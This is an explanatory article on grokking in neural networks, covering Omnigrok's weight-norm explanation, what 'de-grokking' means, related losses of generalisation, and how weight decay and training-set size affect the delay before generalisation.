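# Omnigrok and de-grokking: how training data and weight norm affect delayed and lost generalisation

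## What is grokking, and what does "de-grokking" mean?

Grokking is a pattern in the training of some neural networks. The network fits its training data almost perfectly but does badly on other data of the same kind for a long time. After much more training on the same examples, it becomes good at the other data too. Researchers also call this delayed generalisation. The verb "to grok", meaning to understand something thoroughly, comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. "De-grokking" is a rarer word from a 2022 paper on the size of network weights, where it means shortening the delay. The prefix suggests instead that a network has lost its ability to generalise. Such losses do occur, but in different circumstances, and the researchers who found them gave them other names.

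### Accuracy, memorisation and logits

To find out whether a network generalises, researchers divide their examples into a training set and a test set. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce errors on the training set. The test set is not used in training. Training accuracy is the percentage of training examples that the network gets right, and test accuracy is the same percentage for the test set. A network that gets 990 of 1,000 training examples right, but only 300 of 1,000 test examples, has a training accuracy of 99% and a test accuracy of 30%. Much of what it has learned is memorisation, which works for the training examples, like entries in a lookup table, but does not carry over to new ones.

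Researchers often study grokking with modular addition, written a + b mod p, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 113, for example, 70 + 60 gives 17, because 130 divided by 113 leaves 17. Each input can be any whole number from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, few enough to test a network on every pair outside the training set. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 71 comes after 70. A network that has only memorised its training pairs can only guess at the others, and would be right about once in 113 times.

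In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind current language models, on 30% of these pairs. Training accuracy soon reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. They also analysed the network's weights and found a recognisable algorithm that places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. This algorithm had developed gradually before test accuracy jumped, so grokking looks abrupt partly because accuracy counts only right and wrong answers.

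A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. For addition mod 113, the network produces 113 logits for every pair of numbers, and its answer is the one with the highest logit. Suppose instead that there are only three possible answers, with logits of 5, 2 and 0. The formula gives the first answer a probability of about 95%. Doubling all three logits leaves the answer the same but raises its probability above 99%. The usual training objective for classification rewards this extra confidence, as Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, so training can keep changing a network after it reaches 100% training accuracy.

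### The size of the weights

Training can raise the logits by enlarging the weights. The usual measure of the weights' overall size is the weight norm, w, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A toy network with weights of 3 and 4 has a norm of 5. Doubling the weights to 6 and 8 doubles the norm to 10 but doesn't change their direction, because the ratio between them stays the same.

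Weight decay works against this growth by pulling every weight towards zero at each training step, with a strength written λ. Nanda and colleagues used λ = 1 with a learning rate (which sets the size of each step) of 0.001, so each step took away a thousandth of every weight. Under the decay alone, a weight would halve in about 700 steps, so it keeps its size only if the training data keep pushing it back up.

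Training starts from random weights drawn by a standard recipe, and the initialisation scale, α, multiplies all of them. With α = 8, starting weights of 0.05 and −0.02 become 0.4 and −0.16, and the norm is eight times larger. The logits can grow much more. In a three-layer network with ReLU units and no added constants, multiplying every weight by 8 multiplies the logits by 8 × 8 × 8 = 512.

### The original result

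Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI first reported grokking in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers to fill the gaps in tables of arithmetic and algebraic operations, a task they compared to solving a Sudoku. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the team discovered grokking by accident when they let a small network train far past the point where engineers usually stop.

Their best-known run used division mod 97, with half of the table for training. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half showed very little sign of generalisation until 100,000 steps and took almost a million to catch up. The team switched off weight decay for this run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Any explanation of grokking that relies on weight decay therefore has to account for this result.

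Power and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. For one table, built from the rearrangements of five objects, they measured the median time to reach 99% accuracy on unseen entries. When the training set was around 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data increased that time by 40–50%. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training entries and accuracy on the unseen entries tended to stay closer together. The networks did not generalise on a few operations. On one cubic polynomial, they only memorised the training entries, even when trained on 95% of the table.

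The length of the delay also depends on the scale of the starting weights (α) and the strength of weight decay (λ). In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on addition mod 97. By a million steps, training accuracy had reached 100% but test accuracy was still near chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% after roughly ten million steps. Raising α from 1 to 100 delayed the jump, while raising λ made it happen sooner, within limits. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tested many configurations and found grokking in nearly all of them at λ of 1.0 or more, but in fewer than 60% at λ = 0.1.

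Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that grokking has no strict definition, and that researchers tend to regard a run as more "grokking-like" when the delay before generalisation is longer, the training accuracy is closer to perfect and the jump in test accuracy is more abrupt. A change in the set-up can therefore make a run less grokking-like without making the resulting network worse.

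### What Omnigrok means by de-grokking

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) use the word in this sense in *Omnigrok*. They attribute grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on weight norm, and they set out to produce and remove the delay at will. They produced it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and starting from unusually large weights. The network fitted the 1,000 images quickly but improved on the test images much later.

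Liu and colleagues use the verb "de-grok" when they discuss training set size. They mapped the error on MNIST against weight norm and number of training examples, then compared two points on the map. The point with more training data had the lower test error. They conclude that larger datasets lead to de-grokking, and define the term in the map's caption, writing that more data "makes learning de-grok (speed up generalization)".

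Omnigrok also uses the term "de-grokking" for a transformer trained on modular addition with p = 113. In this experiment, the data stayed the same, but the weights started at a slightly reduced norm (α = 0.8), which was held constant throughout training. Training and test accuracy then rose together, with almost no delay. Here, as with the larger datasets, de-grokking means that the model reaches good test accuracy sooner.

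Omnigrok reports no collapse of test accuracy as the training set grows. In its experiments, the network never generalises when the training set is too small. The term "de-grokking" could suggest losing the ability to generalise, but "larger datasets lead to de-grokking" does not mean that more data can destroy generalisation.

*To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking also occurs in a much simpler setting, ridge regression, which fits a linear formula with a penalty on large weights. The paper also gives bounds on the grokking time that show how each training setting affects it, so the quantity being controlled is again the length of the delay.

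### Losses of generalisation and their names

A network can lose test accuracy when its training set is reduced. Varma and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition until it reached 100% test accuracy, then continued training it on a smaller subset of the examples. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. They named this ungrokking because it is grokking in reverse.

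A network can also lose generalisation without any training data being removed. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) describes a late fall in test accuracy on the original dataset, after about ten million steps without weight decay. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, call this anti-grokking and distinguish it from ungrokking because it happens without removing data. Test accuracy on MNIST fell to about 50%, well above the 10% expected by chance, so their abstract overstates that result when it describes a return to chance. Their later paper, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), covers the MNIST network, a transformer on modular addition and a small GPT-2-style language model. Test accuracy declined in all three while training accuracy stayed near perfect.

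Misgrokking, a term from Lyu and colleagues, looks similar on a graph but has a different cause. They worked out theoretically which kind of solution training favours early and which it favours late, then built a dataset where only the early kind generalises. A very simple network reached perfect training and test accuracy on this dataset, but its test accuracy suddenly dropped with longer training. Because Lyu and colleagues designed the data to cause this drop, the example shows that it can happen but not that it is common.

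In sample-wise double descent, adding training data can increase test error. In *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, Nakkiran (2019) fitted a new linear model with 1,000 parameters for each training set size. As the number of examples grew, test error fell, rose to a peak at 1,000 examples and fell again. Each point on that curve is a separate model at the end of its training, so the rise doesn't show any model getting worse over time. The task is regression, in which the model predicts a quantity, so the results are given as error rather than accuracy.

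| Phenomenon | What the experimenter changes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | One network over time, or separate networks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-grokking | More training data, or a weight norm held constant at a small value | Becomes near perfect, as in grokking | Rises sooner, with little or no delay | Separate networks |
| Ungrokking | Further training on too small a subset of the data | Stays high on the remaining examples | Falls from perfect to near zero | One network |
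| Anti-grokking | Nothing but the length of training | Stays near perfect | Falls after a long period of good generalisation | One network |
| Misgrokking | Length of training, on data chosen to favour the early solution | Stays perfect | Starts perfect, then drops suddenly | One network |
| Sample-wise double descent | Number of training examples | Exact fit up to the peak in test error, inexact beyond it | Error falls, rises and falls again | Separate models |

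The entry in the last column determines what each phenomenon can be evidence for. Comparing separate networks can show that one set-up gives better results than another, but only following one network through time can show that it generalised and then stopped. Prakash and Martin write that "Grokking is not always the end of training." If they are right, a network that has reached high test accuracy can lose it again while its training accuracy remains close to perfect.

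## How does the size of a network's weights affect generalisation?

In Omnigrok, Liu and colleagues explain grokking by comparing how well a network can fit its training data at a given weight norm with how well it then does on test data. At large norms, the network fits the training data perfectly but does poorly on test data. A network that starts with a large norm generalises only after its weights have shrunk, which can take a very long time when weight decay is weak.

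### Loss at a fixed weight norm

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The loss depends on every weight at once, so it has far too many dimensions to plot. Liu and colleagues simplify it by treating the weights as a norm and a direction. For each norm w, they search for the direction that gives the lowest training loss. With θ for the full list of weights, ‖θ‖ for its norm and L for the loss, they want

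θ*(w) = argmin L_train(θ), over all θ with ‖θ‖ = w,

where "argmin" means the θ that makes the expression smallest. The reduced losses are the ordinary losses of that one network:

reduced training loss at w = L_train(θ*(w))

reduced test loss at w = L_test(θ*(w))

Training selects the network θ*(w) at norm w without using the test data, and the reduced test loss measures how well that network does on new examples. Another network with the same norm might do much better.

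To measure the curves, Liu and colleagues multiply a network's standard starting weights by α and keep the norm fixed during training. If a training step changes the norm from 10 to 10.2, for example, they multiply all the weights by 10/10.2 before the next step. Once training has converged, they treat the result as θ*(w). They train a separate network for each point on the curves, using a different α each time. The procedure can miss the true minimum. For a transformer trained on modular addition, the training loss rose again above α = 4, and Liu and colleagues suspect a problem with the optimisation.

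When training data are scarce, the reduced training loss plotted against weight norm is L-shaped: it is high at small norms, then falls and stays close to zero as the norm grows. The reduced test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum at a norm wc. Below wc the network fits neither set well, and above it the network fits the training set perfectly but does badly on the test set. Liu and colleagues call the middle range, where test loss is lowest, the Goldilocks zone. They describe the U shape as "empirically common rather than provably universal".

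The name comes from *The Goldilocks zone* (Fort and Scherlis, 2018), which used it for something slightly different. Fort and Scherlis measured the curvature of the loss at random settings of the weights, before training. They found a range of norms where the loss curves upwards in unusually many directions, and standard starting weights fall within it. When they restricted training to a small random slice of the possible weights, the network reached high accuracy only if the slice overlapped this range. Their zone is therefore a good place to begin training, but this does not imply that a fully trained network has its lowest test loss there.

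### A run that starts with large weights

Suppose a network starts at twice the norm wc. At that size, many weight settings fit the training data perfectly, and one is usually close enough that a small change brings the training loss near zero. The network is then in a connected set of weight settings that all fit the training data. The training loss is flat across this set, so without weight decay the network would stay where it is. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero at every step while the training data keep the network within the set, so its norm slowly falls. Test accuracy improves as the network enters the Goldilocks zone. A network that starts with small weights cannot fit the training data until its norm is close to wc, so it learns to fit and to generalise at about the same time.

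*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) trains a model with two weights, a and b, that receives two numbers x and y and computes ax + by. The model has to learn addition from a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. It starts at a = −1 and b = 1, where its answer is 0. Training raises both weights equally, and within about ten steps the model reaches a = 0 and b = 2, which fits the example. But with these weights the model just doubles the second number, so for 3 + 5 it gives 10. Every pair of weights with a + b = 2 fits the example, and weight decay gradually moves the model through these pairs to the one with the smallest norm, a = b = 1, which adds correctly. This takes a few hundred steps, or longer if the decay is weaker.

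Weight decay helps here because the solution with the smallest norm happens to be the right one. If the task had been to double the second number, the same training example would still fit, since twice 1 is 2, but weight decay would have moved the model from the right rule to the wrong one.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, make the same reservation about their own theorem, which doesn't by itself imply any improvement in test loss. They prove that training has two phases when weight decay is very weak. The network first behaves as if there were no weight decay and settles on the valley floor. Then, at a time of around 1/λ, it starts to drift slowly along the floor, reducing its norm. They call Omnigrok's version of this explanation informal. Their theorem also assumes that training without weight decay would settle at finite weights. This excludes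 classification tasks in which the network can separate the training examples perfectly, as in the original grokking experiments, because the weights then keep growing.

### How long the drift takes

Liu and colleagues estimate the delay by ignoring the training data during the drift. Weight decay then shrinks the norm at a rate proportional to its current size:

dw/dt = −λw, which gives w(t) = w0 e^(−λt)

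Here t is time and w0 is the norm at the start of the drift. The network generalises when its norm has fallen to wc. Setting w(t) equal to wc and taking logarithms gives

t ≈ ln(w0/wc) / λ

So halving λ doubles the delay, while enlarging the starting weights has a much weaker effect because of the logarithm.

At each training step, AdamW, the algorithm used in many of these experiments, shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives λ = 0.1 as a typical value for language models. With that value and a learning rate of 0.001, each step removes one ten-thousandth of each weight, so a network that starts at twice wc needs ln 2 / 0.0001, or about 6,900, steps to shrink to wc. With λ = 0.05 it needs about 13,900. Starting at eight times wc instead of twice only triples the delay, because ln 8 is three times ln 2.

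The formula is approximate because the training data affect the drift. In Musat's example, the data keep a + b close to 2, so only the difference between the two weights shrinks exponentially.

### Producing the delay on purpose

Liu and colleagues first tested their account on an artificial task. They generated data with a small teacher network and trained a student network with the same structure to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The student had 100 training examples and 100 test examples. Its reduced test loss was lowest at α ≈ 1, the teacher's own scale, and its reduced training loss was close to zero from α = 1 upwards. They then trained students normally for 100,000 steps, counting an output as correct if its error was below 0.01.

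With α = 0.5, the student generalised quickly whether λ was 0, 0.03 or 1. With α = 2, it didn't generalise at all when λ was 0, generalised after a long delay when λ was 0.03, and generalised sooner when λ was 1. In a finer set of runs between λ = 0.03 and λ = 1, the time to reach 95% training accuracy did not depend on λ, but the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it, as the formula predicts.

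Results on real data were less tidy. For the MNIST experiment with 1,000 digit images and enlarged starting weights, Liu and colleagues trained a three-layer network with squared error, where the target is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. A reviewer suspected that grokking on MNIST depended on this unusual choice of loss. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and found a wider Goldilocks zone. They had to multiply the starting weights by α = 100 to produce a delay. Test accuracy rose to 30–40% early on, stayed there for a long time and then climbed to about 75%, while training accuracy remained at 100%. In a three-layer network, α = 100 makes the initial logits roughly a million times larger, and nobody would normally start training from such weights.

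Omnigrok also tests text, using a network trained to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. With 1,000 reviews, α = 6 and λ = 1, the network fitted the training set within 100 steps but did not begin to generalise until around step 1,000. The improvement was more gradual than on MNIST. A network with standard starting weights generalised early, but it also had no weight decay, so the comparison changes two settings at once.

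The molecular experiment raises a problem for the explanation. The task was to predict polarisability, which is how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electron cloud, for molecules from a database called QM9. With 200 training molecules and α = 3, test loss fell sharply at around 10,000 steps. With α = 1 there was no such delay. Neither network had weight decay, so the formula predicts that the enlarged network never generalises. Liu and colleagues infer that some other feature of training was acting as a regulariser, an influence that favours simpler or smaller solutions. The result also seems to conflict with a statement by Boursier and colleagues that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression tasks without weight decay. However, their theory describes training with infinitely small steps, and it may leave out regularising effects of practical training.

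### Testing the delay against weight decay

If the formula is right, plotting the delay against 1/λ should give a straight line. Liu and colleagues checked this with a transformer trained on 30% of the pairs in addition mod 113. The relationship held while both λ and the training time varied about a hundredfold. Runs from some random starting weights consistently took longer than others, but each followed the same pattern. On MNIST, with 1,000 images and α = 9, the relationship held only for λ between roughly 0.1 and 1. Stronger decay interfered with training. With weaker decay, the network generalised sooner than the formula predicts, and they again suggest that another regulariser may be responsible.

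*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on addition mod 97, with a learning rate of 0.001 and ten runs for each value of λ. Every run generalised when λ was between 0.1 and 1. The average time to reach 99% test accuracy, including the time spent memorising, fell from 12,700 steps at λ = 0.1 to 2,100 at λ = 1, a sixfold drop for ten times as much decay. The paper's figures imply that the delay after memorisation fell more steeply, from about 12,000 steps to about 1,000. The formula gives 9,700 and 1,140 for the measured norms, which is reasonably close.

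The formula is harder to judge outside that range. No network generalised within 15,000 steps at λ = 0.01 or below, as one would expect. Even at λ = 0.01 the weights lose only one part in 100,000 per step, so the runs were too short for much drift. At λ = 2 only three of the ten networks generalised, and at λ = 5 none did. The networks at λ = 2 already had a small norm when they memorised the training set, so little drift remained.

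Truong and colleagues also kept λ at 1 and varied the modulus p. For p = 53, the formula gives a delay of about 1,700 steps, and the measured average was 2,086. For p = 127, it gives about 1,000 steps, but the measured delay was 585. Both the estimated and measured delays are shorter for the larger p, although the second estimate is about 70% too high. These estimates are not forecasts either, since the calculation uses the norm that each network had after generalising.

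The formula fails at λ = 0, where it predicts an infinite delay. The best-known run of Power and colleagues had no weight decay and still generalised after almost a million steps. Lyu and colleagues also found that a network trained on modular addition without weight decay eventually generalises perfectly, although more gradually. Weight decay is therefore one way to end the delay, usually a fast one, but it isn't always necessary.

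### Holding the norm fixed

Transformers grok modular addition even with standard starting weights. This is consistent with the idea that large weights cause the delay, because the weights become large during training. Liu and colleagues tracked the norm during such a run, with λ = 1. It rose as the transformer memorised its training pairs, peaked during overfitting, and had fallen below its starting value by the time the transformer generalised. The w0 in the formula should therefore be the norm after memorisation, which can be much larger than the norm at the start.

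If the growth of the weights causes the delay, preventing that growth should remove the delay. Liu and colleagues tested this in their de-grokking experiment with α = 0.8. After every training step, they rescaled the transformer's weights to their starting norm, using the procedure from the reduced-loss measurements. Training could still change the direction of the weights, but the transformer could no longer memorise by making them larger, and the delay almost disappeared.

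The experiment shows that the delay in learning modular addition is avoidable. It doesn't show that the transformer needs a particular norm to generalise, because α = 0.8 is only one value. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments with many different values, in which networks grokked at whatever norm they were held at, but later at higher norms. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) traces most of this effect to the size of the logits.

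### The rescaling objection

Lyu and colleagues raise a basic objection to the Goldilocks zone. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases (added constants), multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies every logit by c^L, so the network gives the same answers. Any classifier possible at one norm is therefore possible at every other norm, so a small norm cannot improve generalisation by ruling out bad classifiers.

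Rescaling does change the loss, and this alone can produce an L and a U. Imagine a two-layer network that chooses between two answers. It gets every training example right and 90% of test examples right, and the logit of its chosen answer always leads by the same amount. Multiplying the weights by about 3.2 makes that lead ten times larger. The cross-entropy losses are then:

| Lead of the chosen answer | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
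|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 90% |

Scaling up a network's weights can enlarge its outputs without changing its accuracy. The training loss then falls to zero, while the test loss falls and then rises because the network becomes extremely confident in its wrong answers. A U-shaped test loss is therefore weak evidence that weight norm affects which answers a network gets right. Liu and colleagues have better evidence from MNIST, where the percentage of wrong test answers also rose when they increased the norm, so overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation. The objection also doesn't apply to their teacher-student experiment. Those networks used tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, so rescaling the weights changes more than the size of the network's outputs.

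Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe (2024), in *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization*, found a related problem with Fort and Scherlis's original zone. They consider networks in which rescaling the weights only rescales the logits. Multiplying the starting weights of an L-layer network by α can be cancelled by dividing the logits by α^L and multiplying the learning rate by α². For a three-layer network with α = 8, that means dividing the logits by 512 and using a learning rate 64 times larger. The network then trains exactly as the original does, but with larger weights. With this adjustment, any starting norm can lie in the zone. When large starting weights do affect training, they do so by enlarging the logits and making each training step smaller relative to the weights.

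Even if the same classifiers exist at every weight norm, as the rescaling objection holds, training finds different ones at different norms. Reduced loss already reflects this, because it describes the network that training finds. Lyu and colleagues explain why the norm matters. When the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction has a large effect on the outputs, so the network can fit its training data while keeping almost all the random features it started with and adjusting only how it combines them. Weight decay gradually reduces this effect, until the network has to change the direction of its weights substantially to keep fitting the data. For large α and small λ, Lyu and colleagues prove that this switch comes at a time close to ln(α)/λ, which has the same form as Omnigrok's estimate. Their proof covers networks in which rescaling the weights only rescales the outputs, as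 in the objection, but it also requires smooth units. That excludes ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, although they suggest how the proof might be extended.

Lyu and colleagues illustrated the two kinds of solution by training a model to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their theory predicts that the early solution reproduces the known entries and fills every gap with zero. The late solution relies on the fact that all the rows are multiples of one another, which is enough to recover the missing entries. With α = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the model fitted the known entries in about ten steps, but its test loss did not drop until about a million. The simple formula gives around 230,000 steps, about a quarter of the observed number. The late solution is better here because it suits multiplication tables. On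 the data they designed to produce misgrokking, a similar switch from the early to the late solution lowers test accuracy.

A falling weight norm is therefore not enough to predict when a network will generalise. Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024), in *Deep Grokking*, repeated the MNIST experiment with α = 8 and networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers, each trained on either 5,000 or 7,000 images. For a given depth, the norm fell smoothly and almost identically with both training sets. Yet the four-layer network grokked with 5,000 images and generalised without a clear delay with 7,000. This is compatible with Omnigrok, in which more data widen the Goldilocks zone, but it means the norm at which a network generalises depends on the amount of training data.

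## What does adding training data do to the delay?

According to Omnigrok, more training data shortens the delay because large weights then do less harm on test data. Liu and colleagues showed this on MNIST by repeating their reduced-loss measurements with training sets of different sizes, this time recording the percentage of wrong answers on training and test images. They plotted training error and test error as separate maps, each against weight norm and number of training images.

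### The MNIST map

Liu and colleagues compare three points on the maps. At point A, the network has standard starting weights (α = 1) and both errors are low. Point B has a larger norm and a training error that is still low, but its test error is higher, so a network that starts there groks. Point C has more training images than B and a lower test error. With that many images, even a network with large weights does fairly well on the test set. Shrinking the weights therefore improves the test error less, and the delay becomes shorter or disappears.

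On the map of test error, each line of equal error is shaped like a thumb pointing towards smaller training sets. Its width at a given number of images is the range of weight norms that achieve that error or better, which shows how wide the Goldilocks zone is. The range narrows as the training set shrinks, until only one norm is left at the tip. With even fewer images, no norm achieves that error. Liu and colleagues use the tip to define the critical data size.

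Each line has its own tip, so the critical training set size on MNIST depends on the chosen error threshold. The threshold matters less in modular arithmetic, where networks tend to finish either far from perfect accuracy or very close to it.

Liu and colleagues also measured how long ordinary training runs on MNIST took to generalise. This time rose rapidly as the training set shrank towards the critical size, much as Power and colleagues had found with their arithmetic tables.

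With enough data, large starting weights no longer produce a delay. On IMDb with 1,000 reviews, a network with large weights can have a low training error and a high test error. With the full dataset of 50,000 reviews, the curves of training and test error against weight norm are both U-shaped, so both errors are high at large norms. A network that starts with large weights therefore doesn't go through a long period of near-perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy. On QM9, the training and test curves also become similar when the number of molecules is large.

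On IMDb and QM9, the gap between the training and test curves closes partly because the networks fit their training data worse at large norms, so the smaller gap is only partly a sign of better generalisation. The poor fit probably reflects the optimisation problem that Liu and colleagues also suspected in modular addition. On MNIST with cross-entropy loss, the gap closes because test error stays low at large norms when the training set is large, so both curves look like an L.

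### A toy model of addition

The MNIST map doesn't explain why transformers grok modular addition from standard starting weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this grokking to the representation, the internal values that stand for each input. They studied representations with a small network that learns ordinary addition. The network gives each number a position on a line, adds the positions of the two inputs and passes the total to a decoder, which has to produce the code for the right answer.

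If the positions are in order and evenly spaced, 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 give the decoder the same total, so an example of one also teaches it the other. With random positions, the totals differ and the decoder has to learn each pair separately. For the numbers 0 to 99, there are 5,050 different pairs but only 199 possible sums.

Liu and colleagues describe the positions by their messiness, m:

position = m × (random position) + (1 − m) × (ordered position)

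The positions are random at m = 1 and perfectly ordered at m = 0. For each combination of m and the decoder's weight norm w, Liu and colleagues trained only the direction of the decoder's weights, then recorded the training and test loss. The training loss is high at small norms, falls steeply as the norm grows, and is almost flat and close to zero at large norms. Messiness (m) strongly affects test loss but has little effect on training loss, because a decoder with large weights can memorise its examples even when the positions are random.

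They then worked out how w and m would change together if both were free to move. With ℓ for the reduced training loss and η for the learning rate, which they take to be the same for both,

dw/dt = −η(∂ℓ/∂w + λw)

dm/dt = −η ∂ℓ/∂m

Weight decay acts directly only on w. Messiness falls only if the training loss pushes it down. On a chart with the logarithm of w on the horizontal axis and m on the vertical axis, a typical run passes through five points:

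- A to B: The network starts with a small norm and messy positions. The training loss is steep here, so the norm grows quickly until the loss is low.
- B to C: Momentum may carry the network further into the flat region.
- C to D: The training loss has almost no slope, so m stays the same. Weight decay reduces log w at a constant speed, v = ηλ.
- D to E: The network reaches the boundary of the flat region, where a smaller norm would raise the training loss. The slope of the loss pushes back against weight decay and also slightly towards lower messiness. The network slides along the boundary until it reaches E, where the positions are ordered and it generalises.

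The delay is the time from C to E. Let L be the total fall in log w over this stretch, h the total fall in m, and θ the angle between the boundary and the horizontal axis. The leg from C to D has length L − h/tan θ, and the network covers it at speed v. The leg from D to E has length h/sin θ. Only the part of weight decay's pull that points along the boundary moves the network here, so its speed drops to v cos θ. Adding the two times gives

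t = (L − h/tan θ)/v + (h/sin θ)/(v cos θ) = (L + h tan θ)/(ηλ)

If the positions were already in order, h would be zero and the time would be L/(ηλ). This is the earlier formula, ln(w0/wc)/λ, with the learning rate written out. The extra term, h tan θ, accounts for the time needed to put the numbers in order. With L = 2 and h = 1, for example, a boundary at 30° gives t = 2.58/(ηλ), while one at 60° gives t = 3.73/(ηλ), 45% longer.

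The number of training examples affects the delay through the angle θ. Liu and colleagues drew the boundary for 25, 35, 45 and 55 examples, this time defining it as the line where training loss equals 0.02. With 45 and 55 examples, the boundary leads to E. It is less steep with 55, so tan θ is smaller and the network reaches E sooner. With 25 or 35 examples, the boundary doesn't connect to E, so a network that slides along it never reaches the generalising solution.

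A plausible reason for the change in angle is that memorising messy sums takes a larger weight norm as the number of examples grows, while ordered sums need about the same norm. Extra examples would then push the messy end of the boundary towards larger norms and tilt the line.

Liu and colleagues call this path a "thought experiment". They assume that the direction of the decoder's weights settles much faster than w or m changes, and that the positions move in a straight line from random to ordered. The calculation explains why a model trained on 55 examples should generalise sooner than one trained on 45, but it doesn't give the difference in steps.

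A similar chart for MNIST, made with all 60,000 images, replaces the ordered positions with artificial images that give away the digit, mixed with the real images in varying proportions. Neither the training loss nor the test loss changed much with the mixture. The raw pixels are already a good enough representation, so the network doesn't go through a long reordering phase.

### Finding the critical size

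In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for the critical size by training a one-layer transformer on random subsets of the pairs in addition mod 113. With 1,000 or 1,500 pairs, the transformer memorised its training set but did not reach 50% test accuracy. With 2,000 pairs, it grokked. At the critical size, it needed about 3,500 steps to reach 100% test accuracy, although it had memorised the training pairs within the first 500. As they added more pairs, the time to generalise fell to about 500 steps. The time to memorise hardly changed, so the delay shrank.

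The 2,000 pairs are 16% of the full table. For the same task, Liu and colleagues put the critical size at about 25%, or roughly 3,200 pairs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues held the weight norm fixed throughout training and Zhu and colleagues let it change. Varma and colleagues explain why a critical size exists by comparing how efficiently a network can memorise and generalise.

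Chance also affects the measurement. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a small network five times on the same 1,882 pairs, which are 20% of the table for addition mod 97, changing only the random seed. Four runs generalised, after delays of 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalised after 400,000. If they had stopped at 100,000 steps, they would have counted two failures in five. An experiment that ends too early can therefore overestimate the critical size.

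Zhu and colleagues then tested language tasks. Despite the paper's title, their main experiments used one-layer transformers trained from scratch to classify text, not large language models. To produce a delay on IMDb reviews, they followed Omnigrok's recipe, multiplying the starting weights by 10 and using weak weight decay (λ = 0.01). Test accuracy stayed near chance (50%) for about 350,000 steps, then jumped to about 87%.

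Adding data had a more gradual effect on IMDb than in modular addition. Small subsets gave a test accuracy of about 67%, and larger ones about 80%. Zhu and colleagues identify a critical size here too, but beyond it the time to generalise stayed at around 400,000 steps, which is weaker evidence of a speed-up than the sevenfold fall in modular addition. The time to memorise increased with the number of reviews, which could also shorten the delay between memorising and generalising.

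On Yelp, another collection of reviews, Zhu and colleagues had to cut the training set to 10% of its 352,232 reviews to produce a clear delay. With larger subsets, the network memorised and generalised at about the same time, which they also call de-grokking. The cut lowered performance by only about 5%, so there was no sharp division between success and failure. In a smaller test on questions about medical abstracts, written as instructions, generalisation again came sooner with more data, although training accuracy fluctuated.

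They suggest that the transition is smoother in language because the datasets are larger to begin with and because language has no single tidy representation like the ordered number line. The second reason fits Omnigrok's comparison of addition with MNIST. A network with only a rough representation of film reviews can still classify many of them correctly, but a rough representation of modular addition is almost useless on new pairs.

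The critical size also depends on the network. When Zhu and colleagues made the IMDb network wider, it needed a larger share of the reviews to reach 80% accuracy. They had enlarged the starting weights in these experiments, so the result may not carry over to ordinary training.

### How large is the speed-up?

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* estimates how the amount of training data affects the time to generalise, using networks with two hidden layers trained on 30%, 50%, 70% or 97% of the table for addition mod 113 or division mod 97. Among the 297 runs that generalised, the time to reach 95% test accuracy was roughly proportional to D^(−2.04), where D is the fraction of the table used for training. Doubling the training set therefore made generalisation about four times faster, while doubling the network's width made it only 1.2 times faster. The exponent was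 similar for both tasks. When a value of D was left out of the fit, predictions for that value were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

A power law like this cannot hold close to the critical size, because it gives a finite time for every training set, however small. For a 1% cut in training data, it predicts at most a few per cent more training, far less than the 40–50% that Power and colleagues measured near the threshold. Their task and network were different, but the contrast suggests that extra examples help most just above the critical size and less as the training set grows.

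In the same sweep, weight decay mattered less when data were plentiful. Omnigrok's account predicts this, since the weights of a network that already performs well at large norms don't have to shrink as much.

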